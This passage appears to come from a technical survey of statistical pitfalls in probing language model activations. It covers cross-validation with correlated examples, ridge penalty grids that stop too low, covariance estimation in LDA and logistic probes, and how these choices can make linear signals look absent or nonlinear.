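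Much of that error is the same at every λ and so doesn't affect the choice. The difference between GCV at the best λ and GCV at a very large one has a smaller standard error, but this is still about as large as the expected difference, 0.009. Chance can easily make the very large penalty look better. A researcher who selects it loses only 0.009 of R², so the choice is close to the best possible, but the penalty shrinks the probe's weights almost to zero.

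## When generalized cross-validation chooses badly

GCV's guarantees assume independent examples, and probing datasets often violate that assumption. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations and the same label, and so do prompts written from one template. In such data, ordinary GCV can underestimate the error, especially at small penalties. A researcher who relies on it may select a λ far too small and then get a null result on new text.

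### Exact copies of a prompt

Suppose a dataset contains m copies of each prompt, always with the same activation and label, so that n rows hold only n/m distinct prompts. Copying doesn't change XᵀX/n or Xᵀy/n. At a given λ, the probe therefore has the same weights, training error and degrees of freedom, tr S, as it would without the copies. The correct formula divides tr S by the number of distinct prompts:

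GCV = training error / (1 − m tr S/n)².

The ordinary formula leaves out the factor m and so corrects too little.

With four copies of each of 2,048 distinct prompts, the running example has 8,192 rows. The best λ is 8, which gives an expected R² of 0.02 on new prompts, but ordinary GCV estimates 0.28. Without a penalty, the probe fits every label, so the training error is zero, while 1 − tr S/n is still 0.75. GCV therefore estimates an R² of 1 for a probe that would score −0.70 on new prompts, and it selects the smallest λ in the grid. Leave-one-out cross-validation fails in the same way, because three copies of the omitted row remain in the training set.

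### Partly correlated examples

Real examples are rarely exact copies. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, derived a correction for any pattern of correlation. They describe the pattern with an n × n matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between examples i and j, and they assume that the activations are Gaussian and that the label noise has the same correlations. Their correction is equivalent to these steps:

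1. Compute h = tr S/n from the training activations, as in ordinary GCV.
2. Find the number τ for which the average of c/(c + τ), over all eigenvalues c of C, equals h.
3. Compute h₂, the average of (c/(c + τ))² over the same eigenvalues.
4. Divide the training error by τ(h − h₂).

For independent examples, every c is 1 and the divisor is (1 − h)², which is ordinary GCV. For m exact copies, the divisor is (1 − mh)². Atanasov and colleagues prove inequalities which imply that the correct divisor is never larger than (1 − h)². When noise and activations have the same correlations, any error in ordinary GCV therefore makes the probe look too good.

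In the simulations, the correlation between examples fell exponentially with the distance between them. When it disappeared almost immediately, ordinary GCV and the new corrected version agreed. When it lasted for about 100 examples, only the new version found the best λ. Ordinary GCV was wrong, and so was an older correction that accounts for correlated noise but not correlated activations.

The same theory shows how large the error could be for a probe trained on tokens. Suppose the running example has 100,000 tokens, and the correlation between tokens falls by about 10% with each step along the text. An unpenalised probe would score 0.17 on new documents if the tokens were independent. With the correlation, it scores −0.11, about the same as if it had been trained on 15,000 independent tokens. Ordinary GCV estimates this score as 0.42, twice the population R².

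### How near-copies move the peak

Suppose instead that the dataset contains four paraphrases of each prompt, and that both activations and noise have a correlation of 0.99 within each group. The table shows the results for an unpenalised probe in the running example.

| Rows | Distinct prompts | R² if all rows were independent | R² on new prompts | R² estimated by GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2,048 | −0.60 | −1.4 | 0.97 |
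| 16,384 | 4,096 | −0.07 | −4.2 | 0.87 |
| 32,768 | 8,192 | 0.09 | −0.56 | 0.47 |
| 81,920 | 20,480 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The effective sample size in the last two rows is close to the number of distinct prompts. For example, 8,192 independent prompts would give −0.60, almost the same as 32,768 rows of near-copies.

The error now has two peaks. The usual one is still at 4,096 rows, because paraphrases that differ even slightly count as separate examples when the probe has no penalty. The second is near 16,384 rows, or four rows per dimension, where the number of distinct prompts equals the number of dimensions.

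A small ridge penalty flattens the first peak much more than the second. Atanasov and colleagues show that correlation between examples makes a penalty act like a larger one. Here, the penalty acts as if it were about 75 times as large near the first peak, but only about 8 times as large near the second.

### What the correction must know

The corrected formula needs the eigenvalues of C, which the researcher has to assume or estimate. The products of activations in XXᵀ alone aren't enough to estimate them, because they mix correlations between examples with correlations between features. Atanasov and colleagues suggest fitting a simple form, such as exponential decay, or assuming that the correlation between two examples depends only on the distance between them, which could work for tokens in long documents.

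The noise must also have the same correlations as the activations. This is plausible when all paraphrases of a prompt share one label, but not when annotators label each paraphrase separately and make independent mistakes. Atanasov and colleagues show that with independent noise, the training error is no longer proportional to the error on new data, so no formula of this type works unless the researcher knows the noise variance. Independent noise also makes the peak at n = d higher.

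For most probing datasets, it is easier to choose λ by cross-validation, keeping each document or group of paraphrases within a single fold. This takes more computation and has the bias of k-fold cross-validation, but it doesn't require C.

### Rotationally invariant data

Luo and colleagues studied a different class of dependent data, in which rotating the feature space doesn't change the distribution of the training matrix. The features then have no preferred directions, but the examples can depend on one another. The class includes series in which each activation resembles the previous one, data in which all pairs of examples are equally correlated, and heavy-tailed data, in which some activations are much longer than others. Luo and colleagues assume independent label noise, unlike Atanasov and colleagues.

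Generalized cross-validation (GCV) converges to the wrong value when examples are dependent or heavy-tailed. GCV matches the true error for independent examples because of an identity relating the eigenvalues of the sample covariance to those of the true covariance. Dependence or heavy tails break this identity, and the bias grows as the sample eigenvalues move further from the pattern that independent examples would produce.

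ROTI-GCV is a replacement for GCV that doesn't require the researcher to know how the examples are correlated. At each λ, the training error is approximately a known combination of the signal strength and the noise variance, both of which are unknown. The method measures the training error at several values of λ, solves for the two unknowns by least squares, and uses them to estimate the error on new data. In simulations with correlated or heavy-tailed examples, its estimates were more accurate than those of both GCV and leave-one-out.

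The basic method assumes that the signal is unrelated to the principal directions, which is a drawback for probing. Luo and colleagues note that real signals often align with the top directions, and they extend the method to treat a chosen set of directions separately. This extension would suit activations better, but the researcher has to decide which directions to include.

### Averaged probes and early stopping

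GCV can also fail when the examples are independent, if the probe isn't a single ridge regression fitted to all of them. In the two best-understood cases, it can overestimate the error and make a working probe look like a failed one.

GCV can choose badly when the predictor is an average of several probes, each trained on a random subset of the examples. Every example helped train some of the probes but not others, yet GCV treats all the residuals alike. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (Bellec, Du and colleagues, 2024) shows that GCV is inconsistent for any finite number of probes above one, extending Du and colleagues' earlier result for two ridge probes. The proof assumes Gaussian features, a linear target and probes that fit a non-negligible number of directions relative to their sample size.

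Their correction gives the size of the error. Suppose a researcher averages two probes, each trained on half of the examples and each fitting half as many directions as it has training examples. GCV then overestimates the squared error by about 5.6% of a single probe's error. If a single probe's error is close to the target's variance, the estimated R² is about 0.06 too low, which is enough to hide a weak signal. The gap is inversely proportional to the number of probes, so with twenty it would be about 0.006.

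GCV also fails when researchers randomly compress the examples, which is called sketching the observations. To correct for this, Patil and LeJeune double the estimated error of a two-probe average and subtract the estimated error of a single probe, which gives the error of an ordinary ridge probe with an equivalent penalty. The subtraction cancels the error from the random compression, including the part that GCV gets wrong.

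The other case is a probe that a researcher regularizes by stopping gradient descent early instead of adding a penalty. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) proved in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that GCV is inconsistent at almost every stopping time, even for independent Gaussian features and a linear target. This holds even though early stopping shrinks the weights much as ridge does.

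GCV behaves differently for ridge and gradient descent because they leave different fractions of the labels unfitted. Along a direction with sample variance s, ridge leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ), while gradient descent leaves about e^(−st) after training time t. GCV in effect divides an average of the squared fractions by the square of their average. For ridge, this ratio stays bounded as λ goes to zero. For gradient descent with more dimensions than examples, the ratio grows without limit as training continues, because the lowest-variance directions increasingly dominate the averages.

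In a simulation by Patil and colleagues with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, GCV's estimates were far from the true error, while leave-one-out cross-validation stayed accurate throughout training. Someone who used GCV to decide when to stop training could stop much too early, leaving a probe that has barely learned anything. Their proof that leave-one-out is accurate doesn't require a linear target, and they give a shortcut that avoids retraining the probe once per example.

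### Penalty grids that stop too soon

An accurate error estimate doesn't help if the grid of candidates contains no suitable penalty. The right penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is 10 times as large, the weights must be a tenth as large to make the same predictions, and the penalty alpha must be 100 times as large to shrink them by the same proportion.

By default, scikit-learn's RidgeCV tries only three values of alpha: 0.1, 1 and 10. The best alpha in the running example is 16,384. With 4,500 examples, alpha = 10 gives an expected R² of −5.3, compared with 0.037 at the best alpha. A wider grid may still not go high enough. *World Properties without World Models* used values up to 1,000, which may be enough for the vectors in that study, but in the running example alpha = 1,000 still gives an expected R² of −0.34.

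Ridge regression on some activations requires far larger penalties. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether a language model detects when researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to its activations. The study measured how often Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought for each of 500 concepts, then used ridge regression to predict these detection rates from the 5,376-dimensional concept vectors.

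The study chose alpha by three-fold cross-validation inside each of five outer folds, from 25 values between 0.01 and 100 million. Cross-validation selected about 14.7 million in all five outer folds, and the cross-validated R² was 0.444. The grid included two larger penalties, so its upper limit did not determine the choice.

The concept vectors have a mean length of 4,664, so their typical squared length is about 22 million. An alpha of 10 is less than a millionth of that and would act almost like no penalty. The study didn't test the default grid, but the error law gives a rough estimate. If the kth largest variance is proportional to k^−1.2, which is broadly consistent with the reported share of the first principal component, the default grid would have given an R² of about 0.3.

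By this estimate, the default grid would have understated the signal but not hidden it, because the rapidly falling variances limit how much overfitting raises the error. If overfitting raised the error by the same proportion for a weaker signal, with a tuned R² of 0.20, the default grid would lower its score to about zero.

A researcher can detect a grid that is too short by checking whether the selected alpha is the largest or smallest candidate. If it is the largest, the degrees of freedom show whether the grid needs extending. In the running example with 4,500 examples, a probe with alpha = 1,000 still fits about 2,700 directions, so a larger alpha could shrink it much further. The grid extends high enough when, at its largest alpha, the probe fits less than one direction and its predictions are nearly constant.

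The average squared length of the centred activations is a better starting point than a fixed list of alphas, with candidates several powers of ten above and below it. In the running example, this average is 4,096, a quarter of the best alpha. In the introspection study, it is about one and a half times the selected alpha.

### When the signal is too weak to choose a penalty

When the signal is weak, the GCV curve is nearly flat, so the selected λ varies widely. In the running example with 1,000 examples, the best λ is 16.4, but GCV would select values between about 9 and 50 in the middle 80% of repeated datasets. This instability is more a sign of a weak signal than a cause of failure, because it has little effect on accuracy. The expected R² is 0.006 at either end of that range, compared with 0.009 at the best λ.

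The variation matters more in smaller samples. With 250 examples, the best λ is about 66, but in roughly one dataset in seven GCV would select 11 or less, which is enough to turn a tiny positive expected R² into a slightly negative one.

A researcher who wants to measure this variation should draw subsets without replacement. A bootstrap sample of n examples, drawn with replacement, contains repeated rows. GCV treats these copies as independent examples, so it would tend to select penalties that are too small.

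Whether GCV selects the largest λ in a very wide grid depends mainly on one sum. For centred data in which all activations have similar lengths, reducing λ from a very large value lowers GCV only if

Σ yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The sum is positive when examples with similar activations tend to have similar labels. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, it is positive or negative with roughly equal probability, so GCV selects the largest λ about half the time.

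A normal approximation gives these probabilities for the running example:

| Examples | Largest λ selected, no signal | Largest λ selected, population R² of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 41% |
| 250 | 50% | 29% |
| 500 | 50% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2% |

When generalized cross-validation selects the largest λ with 1,000 examples, that is strong evidence against a population R² of 0.20, even though the best probe would score only 0.009. With 100 examples it is almost no evidence, because generalized cross-validation also selects the largest λ in 41% of datasets with this signal.

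This reasoning depends on the signal being aligned with high-variance directions. The sum gives those directions more weight, so a signal in low-variance directions barely affects it. In the earlier example with 96 high-variance directions and the whole signal in the other 4,000, GCV would select the largest λ in about 46% of datasets with 1,000 examples, compared with 52% if there were no signal. The choice of a very large penalty is therefore evidence against a signal in the leading directions, but it gives almost no information about the rest.

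## Logistic and discriminant probes: when poor covariance estimates look like missing linear structure

Many probes are trained to make a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a statement is true or a prompt is harmful. Researchers usually fit them with logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis and score them by AUROC. Errors of scale don't affect AUROC, so these probes can't get a score like an R² of −7.9, but their weights can still point in a poor direction. If a neural network then scores higher on the same activations, a linear signal can look nonlinear.

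### How linear discriminant analysis works

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s. It uses the difference between the two class means, δ, and the within-class covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. A simpler probe, the mean difference, ignores the covariance and uses δ as the weights.

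An example with two coordinates shows what the covariance adds. The first coordinate averages 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. Both coordinates contain the same noise term, with variance 4, and the first also has independent noise with variance 0.25. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so a mean-difference probe ignores the second and has an AUROC of 0.63. LDA subtracts the second coordinate, which has no information about the class on its own, from the first. This cancels the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.92.

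LDA is closely related to ridge regression. A ridge probe fitted to two classes coded as numbers has weights proportional to (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ̂, where the hats mark estimates from the training data. Shrinkage LDA replaces Σ̂ with (1 − α)Σ̂ + ατI, where τ is the average variance per dimension. This gives the same direction as a ridge penalty of λ = ατ/(1 − α), so the earlier results on effective penalties and alignment also apply to shrinkage LDA. Software often sets α with Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 formula, which minimises the expected error of the covariance estimate but may not minimise the error of the probe.

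### How LDA falls to chance

In a yes-or-no version of the running example, the 4,096 features vary independently with variance 1 within each class, and the class means are a distance of 1 apart. The two classes are equally common and coded as +1 and −1, so the population R² is again 0.20. The best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.76.

Define a probe's separation as the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class. For Gaussian scores, AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the best possible separation is D, an LDA probe with more examples than dimensions achieves about

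D × 1/√(1 + 4γ/D²) × √(1 − γ).

The factor 1/√(1 + 4γ/D²) comes from noise in the estimated class means, and √(1 − γ) comes from noise in the estimated covariance. The mean difference doesn't use the covariance, so only the first factor applies to it in this example.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores directions whose eigenvalue is zero. The covariance factor then becomes √(γ − 1)/γ.

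| Examples (n) | γ | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 2,048 | 2.0 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 4,000 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

LDA falls to 0.50 at n = d. With a test set of 500 examples, a researcher couldn't distinguish even its 0.52 at 4,000 training examples from chance. In 1998, Raudys and Duin derived this peak in the error of pseudo-inverse LDA. It has the same cause as the peak for least squares.

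The pseudo-inverse has another problem when n is below d. Along the directions it ignores, training examples of the same class don't vary, so any difference between the class means there separates the training data perfectly. The pseudo-inverse discards that difference. If we add a tiny λ instead, the weights tend towards the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class variation, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. With 1,000 examples in the running example, the tiny-λ version has an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.53 for the pseudo-inverse, although both could be described as "LDA without regularisation".

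*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) describes an extreme case in a family of discriminant methods for text embeddings. When every class has the same number of training examples, the pseudo-inverse in these methods removes all the information that distinguishes the classes. What remains is so arbitrary that changing the number of processor threads changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and by 57 points for one variant. With a ridge penalty in place of the pseudo-inverse, the methods beat the best original variant in 45 of 48 settings.

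Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that, for two Gaussian classes whose variances stay within fixed bounds, the worst-case error of pseudo-inverse LDA tends to 50% as the ratio of dimensions to examples, d/n, goes to infinity. This is no better than guessing, even though the best classifier does much better. A rule that ignores all correlations and divides each coordinate's mean difference by that coordinate's variance can stay above chance, provided that the mean difference is concentrated enough to estimate well. LDA may do better on a particular dataset than in the worst case, but a probe trained on 4,096-dimensional activations from a few dozen labelled texts is close to the situation the theorem describes.

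### Why logistic regression needs a penalty

Logistic regression turns the probe's output f into a probability and minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−yf)) over the training examples, with labels y of +1 and −1, without inverting a covariance matrix. If some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side, doubling the weights makes every term smaller. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. The software stops when it reaches a tolerance or an iteration limit, so the result depends partly on those settings.

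Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss solves this problem. The loss can't fall below zero, while the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so the total has its minimum at finite weights, and that minimum is unique. As λ goes to zero, the direction of the weights tends to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

Candès and Sur worked out in 2020 when logistic regression without a penalty has a finite solution. For Gaussian features and large n and d, a finite solution almost always exists when d/n is below a sharp threshold and almost never exists above it. If the labels are unrelated to the features, the threshold is 1/2, as Thomas Cover's work on random labels in the 1960s had implied. With a stronger signal the threshold is lower, so the data stay separable at larger sample sizes.

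In 4,096 dimensions, random labels are therefore almost always separable with fewer than 8,192 examples. For the yes-or-no running example, the corresponding threshold is about 9,600 examples. A perfect fit to 5,000 training examples doesn't show whether the activations contain a signal. At the 9,600-example threshold, the separating direction has an AUROC of about 0.60, so an unpenalised logistic probe loses much of the signal but doesn't fall to chance as LDA does at n = d.

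Training data are often linearly separable. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested 28 layers on each of six datasets and found that the training data were separable in 152 of the 168 cases. They also compared logistic probes with a tuned penalty to probes with a fixed penalty on six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The fixed penalty matched scikit-learn's default, C = 1, where C is the inverse of the penalty strength. On average, tuning raised accuracy at the best layer by 3.08 percentage points and mean accuracy across all layers by 3.52 points.

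The gains were largest for properties that were harder to decode. On the hate speech dataset HateXplain, tuning raised the best-layer accuracy for Qwen-32B from 68.3% to 75.9%. On statements about cities, both probes were already about 99% accurate for every model. The default penalty understated the weaker signals most, though it didn't produce a null result in any of these cases.

Gao and colleagues explain the effect with a Gaussian model similar to the running example, building on earlier theory of penalised logistic regression. They split the fitted weights into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length b perpendicular to it. The fit affects accuracy only through the ratio a/b, which changes with λ. In this model, two probes trained on independent samples point in similar directions only if a is large compared with b. In their experiments, tuning the penalty made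 the directions more stable. When they dropped 20% of the data at random, the median similarity between repeated fits was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one.

They also tested whether the theory predicts how accuracy changes with n/d on real activations. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86 across 12 settings. This is weak evidence for the theory, because each correlation used only six sample sizes and came from the penalty that gave the best agreement.

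### Between LDA and the mean difference

Increasing λ in (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ̂ moves the probe gradually from LDA to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROC along this whole path for two properties, the truth of answers to TruthfulQA questions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They used one middle layer each from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

In all six cases the best probe used a λ near τ (the average within-class variance per dimension) and had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference, which ignores the covariance, scored between 0.60 and 0.89, so relying on it would have made a nearly perfect signal look weak in some cases. τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so the best λ also depends heavily on the scale of the model's activations.

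*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares several ways of inverting the covariance in a detector of harmful prompts. The detector fits an LDA direction at every layer, projects the prompt's last activation onto each direction, and passes seven summaries of these projections to a small neural network. The paper scores the detector by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

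On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector scored 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, 86.0 with a fixed ridge penalty and 85.2 with a covariance estimate that ignored correlations. With the raw inverse it scored 61.3, far below the 77.2 it scored with random directions. A mean-difference direction scored 85.8, so Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage improved on it by only half a point, while the raw inverse was almost 25 points worse.

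Sample size alone probably doesn't explain this collapse. The full training set has more than 10,000 prompts, and at 10,000 the formula for LDA implies that noise in the covariance would reduce the separation by only about a quarter. A nearly singular covariance matrix could have caused numerical errors. The neural network may have made the collapse worse, because it was trained on the same prompts that determined the directions. If the directions separated those prompts unrealistically well, the network's cut-offs would fail on new prompts.

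With 100 training samples, the fixed penalty scored 81.7 and Ledoit–Wolf scored 79.6, although Mohammad and Bayazıt describe Ledoit–Wolf as better at that sample size. These scores appear to be for Llama-3.1-8B. The fixed penalty was 0.01, about the τ that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the middle of that model, so it may have been close to the best choice by luck. The same penalty would have had almost no effect on Gemma.

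### A linear signal that could pass for nonlinear

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that much of the apparent complexity of the well-studied hallucination signal comes from the difficulty of estimating covariance. They trained probes to distinguish factual answers from hallucinated ones, meaning false or unsupported answers. The models read prewritten answers of both kinds instead of generating their own. The study covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The table gives the average AUROC over all nine model-dataset combinations.

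| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression after whitening | 0.790 |
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |

Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and penalised logistic regression. Lee and colleagues infer that the difficulty of estimating the covariance accounts for about that share of the gap, and that other structure accounts for at most a small remainder.

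The 73% doesn't measure that directly, because it shows how much a regularised covariance estimate adds to the plain mean difference. The paper labels the lower end of the gap "Fisher", but the probe there is the mean difference, and the study doesn't report LDA without shrinkage. As in the two-coordinate example, this gain would exist even if the researchers knew the covariance exactly.

Lee and colleagues' explanation for the remaining 0.032 is also uncertain. They suggest that the activations aren't quite Gaussian or that the logistic penalty in effect selects features. Another possibility is that the Ledoit–Wolf formula gave too little shrinkage for prediction. Sadeghi and Becker reached at least 0.96 on TruthfulQA with a λ near τ and no logistic regression, although they used different models and data splits.

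Other results in the study support the broader conclusion much better. The neural network matched penalised logistic regression to within 0.002 in all nine combinations, so there was no sign of nonlinear signal that the linear probe missed. The study also shows how a researcher could have concluded the opposite. The table compares probes on instruction-tuned versions of the three models, again averaged over the datasets.

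| Probe | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, C = 1 | 0.889 | 0.935 |
| Neural network | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, C = 0.001 | 0.921 | 0.957 |

With the default penalty, the neural network outperforms the linear probe at both layers, which would normally suggest a nonlinear encoding. But the linear probe outperforms the network at both layers when its penalty is 1,000 times as strong. The activations and labels didn't change, so the network's apparent advantage came from the linear probe's default penalty being too weak.

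Whitening could have led to a similar mistake. It lowered the logistic probe's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, below even that of the mean-difference probe. Someone who whitened the activations for the linear probe but not for the neural network would have found a gap of 0.16 between the two. Very noisy covariance estimates help explain the drop, because five-fold cross-validation leaves about 3,300 training examples for TruthfulQA and 4,700 for FaithDial, while the activations have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions.

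Lee and colleagues also removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, and AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this to confirm that the direction is necessary, but the same would happen for any property, because once the class means are equal, the best linear predictor of the label is a constant. In the two-coordinate example, removing the mean difference leaves only the shared noise, even though the best probe relied on both coordinates.

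### A gap that more data did not close

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested this explanation with far more data and found that it accounted for only part of the gap. They had three small models answer trivia questions and appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict from the activation at the appended word whether the word matched the answer's correctness. They balanced the four combinations so that neither the answer nor the appended word alone could reveal the label.

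They fitted LDA to 20,000 randomly chosen examples and then to the full training set, which had 643,000 examples for Gemma and 1.22 million for each of the other models. The table gives AUROC on new questions from the same dataset, TriviaQA.

| Model | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, all examples | Neural network, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | not reported | 0.711 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.687 |
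| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

Using all the data closed 41% of the gap between LDA and the neural network for Llama and 25% for Qwen. Part of the missing linear signal was therefore an estimation failure. (For Llama, the layer with the best validation score also changed, from 14 to 16, so not all of the gain comes from a better fit at one layer.)

The formula for LDA's separation predicts a drop of roughly this size. It also holds for unequal variances, because rescaling the activations doesn't affect LDA without shrinkage. If we treat the full-data AUROC as the true linear signal, the formula predicts AUROCs of 0.546 for Llama and 0.576 for Qwen with 20,000 examples, somewhat below the measured scores.

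It also suggests that noise in the class means was a bigger problem than noise in the covariance. For Llama with 20,000 examples, noise in the means reduces the separation by 55%, while noise in the covariance reduces it by only 8%. When the signal is weak, a training set can be large enough to estimate the covariance well but too small to estimate the mean difference.

Shrinkage made almost no difference on the full data. The Ledoit–Wolf formula gave an α below 0.0001 in every case. When Bhandari and colleagues tuned α on validation data instead, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.617, and the other models' scores changed by less than 0.001. But shrinking the covariance estimate until no correlations remained lowered the validation AUROCs from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65.

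They conclude that errors in the covariance don't explain the remaining gap. That is probably right, but it doesn't rule out every estimation error. The Ledoit–Wolf formula assumes independent examples, and these are far from independent because all 1.22 million come from only 20,000 questions. Tuning the shrinkage on separate validation questions avoids that problem, but shrinkage can't fully make up for noisy class means. Training on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 questions would show whether LDA was still improving with more data.

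They also cut the activations down to their leading directions, but only for Gemma with the neural network. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, the network kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 56% on PopQA, a dataset about obscure entities. With 16 directions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but was no longer significant on PopQA. A researcher who chose the number of directions on TriviaQA could therefore get a false negative on PopQA. The experiment doesn't show whether truncation would widen or narrow the gap between linear and nonlinear probes.

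### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably that Bhandari and colleagues' label is a product, like disc colour in the Othello example. It equals correctness (+1 or −1) times the appended word (+1 for "True", −1 for "False"). A linear probe can't decode this product unless the model has already compared the two factors, but a neural network can multiply them itself.

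Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be doing this. In that case, the gap shows that agreement between word and answer isn't fully linear, although correctness itself might be. A simple test would be to train separate linear probes on the examples that end in "True" and those that end in "False". Within each group, the label is either correctness or its opposite. If the linear probes matched the neural network, the gap would come from the choice of target.

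Lee and colleagues' label has no such product built in. Their signal is also much stronger, and linear probes already reach 0.952, so a nonlinear probe has little room to improve. Their largest training set had only 16,000 examples, which may be too few for a neural network to learn a subtle nonlinear pattern. The tie between their linear and nonlinear probes therefore doesn't show that a network trained on a million examples would gain nothing.

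The models also differed in size. Lee and colleagues mainly studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while Bhandari and colleagues used models with 2 to 3 billion. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Lee and colleagues' linear probes on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters still had AUROCs between 0.865 and 0.948, depending on the model and dataset.

Whether the model wrote the answers may matter more. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues took the mean difference they had found with pre-written answers and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B generated. The AUROC was 0.477, close to chance, and the mean difference computed from the generated answers was almost perpendicular to the original one. Their conclusions about a simple linear signal may therefore not apply to a model's own answers, which Bhandari and colleagues studied.

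### When the mean difference is the safer detector

The mean difference can't fail by inverting a noisy covariance matrix, but it has a weakness of its own. With equally common classes, its separation is about

‖δ‖² / √(δᵀΣδ + (4/n) tr Σ²).

The term (4/n) tr Σ² comes from noise in the estimated class means. It depends on squared variances, so a few high-variance directions can dominate it even if they are unrelated to the property.

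In the earlier example with 96 directions of variance 100 and 4,000 of variance 1, whether LDA beats the mean difference depends on where the signal lies. Suppose there are 20,000 examples and the best possible AUROC is 0.76. The mean difference reaches 0.76 if the signal lies in the high-variance directions, but only 0.52 if it lies in the low-variance directions. LDA scores 0.68 in both cases.

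The mean difference is therefore the safer choice when n is close to or below d and the researcher can't tune a penalty, especially if the signal is likely to lie in high-variance directions. For example, Gao and colleagues found that on Common, one of their harder datasets, the mean difference beat logistic regression with the default penalty on all six models, by up to 4.1 percentage points. Logistic regression with a tuned penalty beat both on every model.

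The mean difference can also be safer when the test data differ from the training data. In Bhandari and colleagues' study, the mean difference for Qwen had a validation AUROC of only 0.54 on TriviaQA but 0.67 on PopQA, where LDA scored 0.60 and the neural network 0.57. This result was an exception, and the PopQA labels count requests for clarification as wrong answers, which may have affected the comparison.

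The best choice of probe can depend on the embedding model as well as the number of dimensions. Qu compared shrinkage LDA with a tuned linear probe and with a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, which is closely related to the mean difference. Shrinkage LDA won in all 16 settings on embeddings from E5-Mistral, which is built from a language model. It had no such general advantage on two other embedding models. Based on tests, Qu attributed this to the models themselves rather than to their number of dimensions.

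With enough labels to tune λ, a researcher doesn't have to choose between LDA and the mean difference in advance. A grid from well below τ to about 1,000τ includes probes close to each, and the researcher can select among them using validation data. With only a few dozen labels, that selection is unreliable, and the mean difference is a reasonable default.

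## How the choice of score and data split produces below-chance results

With 20,000 examples, the unpenalised probe in the running example has an expected R² of −0.006, but its outputs correlate with the target at about 0.31. The highest correlation any linear probe could reach is 0.45, the square root of the population R². R² can be negative while the correlation is clearly positive because R², unlike correlation and AUROC, depends on the scale of the outputs. However, some ways of splitting the data push correlation and AUROC far below chance while barely changing R².

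### Errors of scale and errors of direction

Let r be the correlation between a probe's outputs and the target on new data, and let s be the standard deviation of the outputs divided by that of the target. If outputs and target have the same mean, then

R² = r² − (s − r)².

The term r² is the R² the probe would have if its outputs were on the best possible scale, and (s − r)² is the amount R² drops because the scale is wrong. A weak probe therefore scores best when its predictions vary much less than the target. If r is positive, R² is negative whenever s is more than twice r. At 20,000 examples, s is 0.64 and r is 0.31, so R² is slightly negative.

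| Examples (n) | s, no penalty | Correlation, no penalty | Correlation, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 5.8 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 4,500 | 2.9 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 8,192 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

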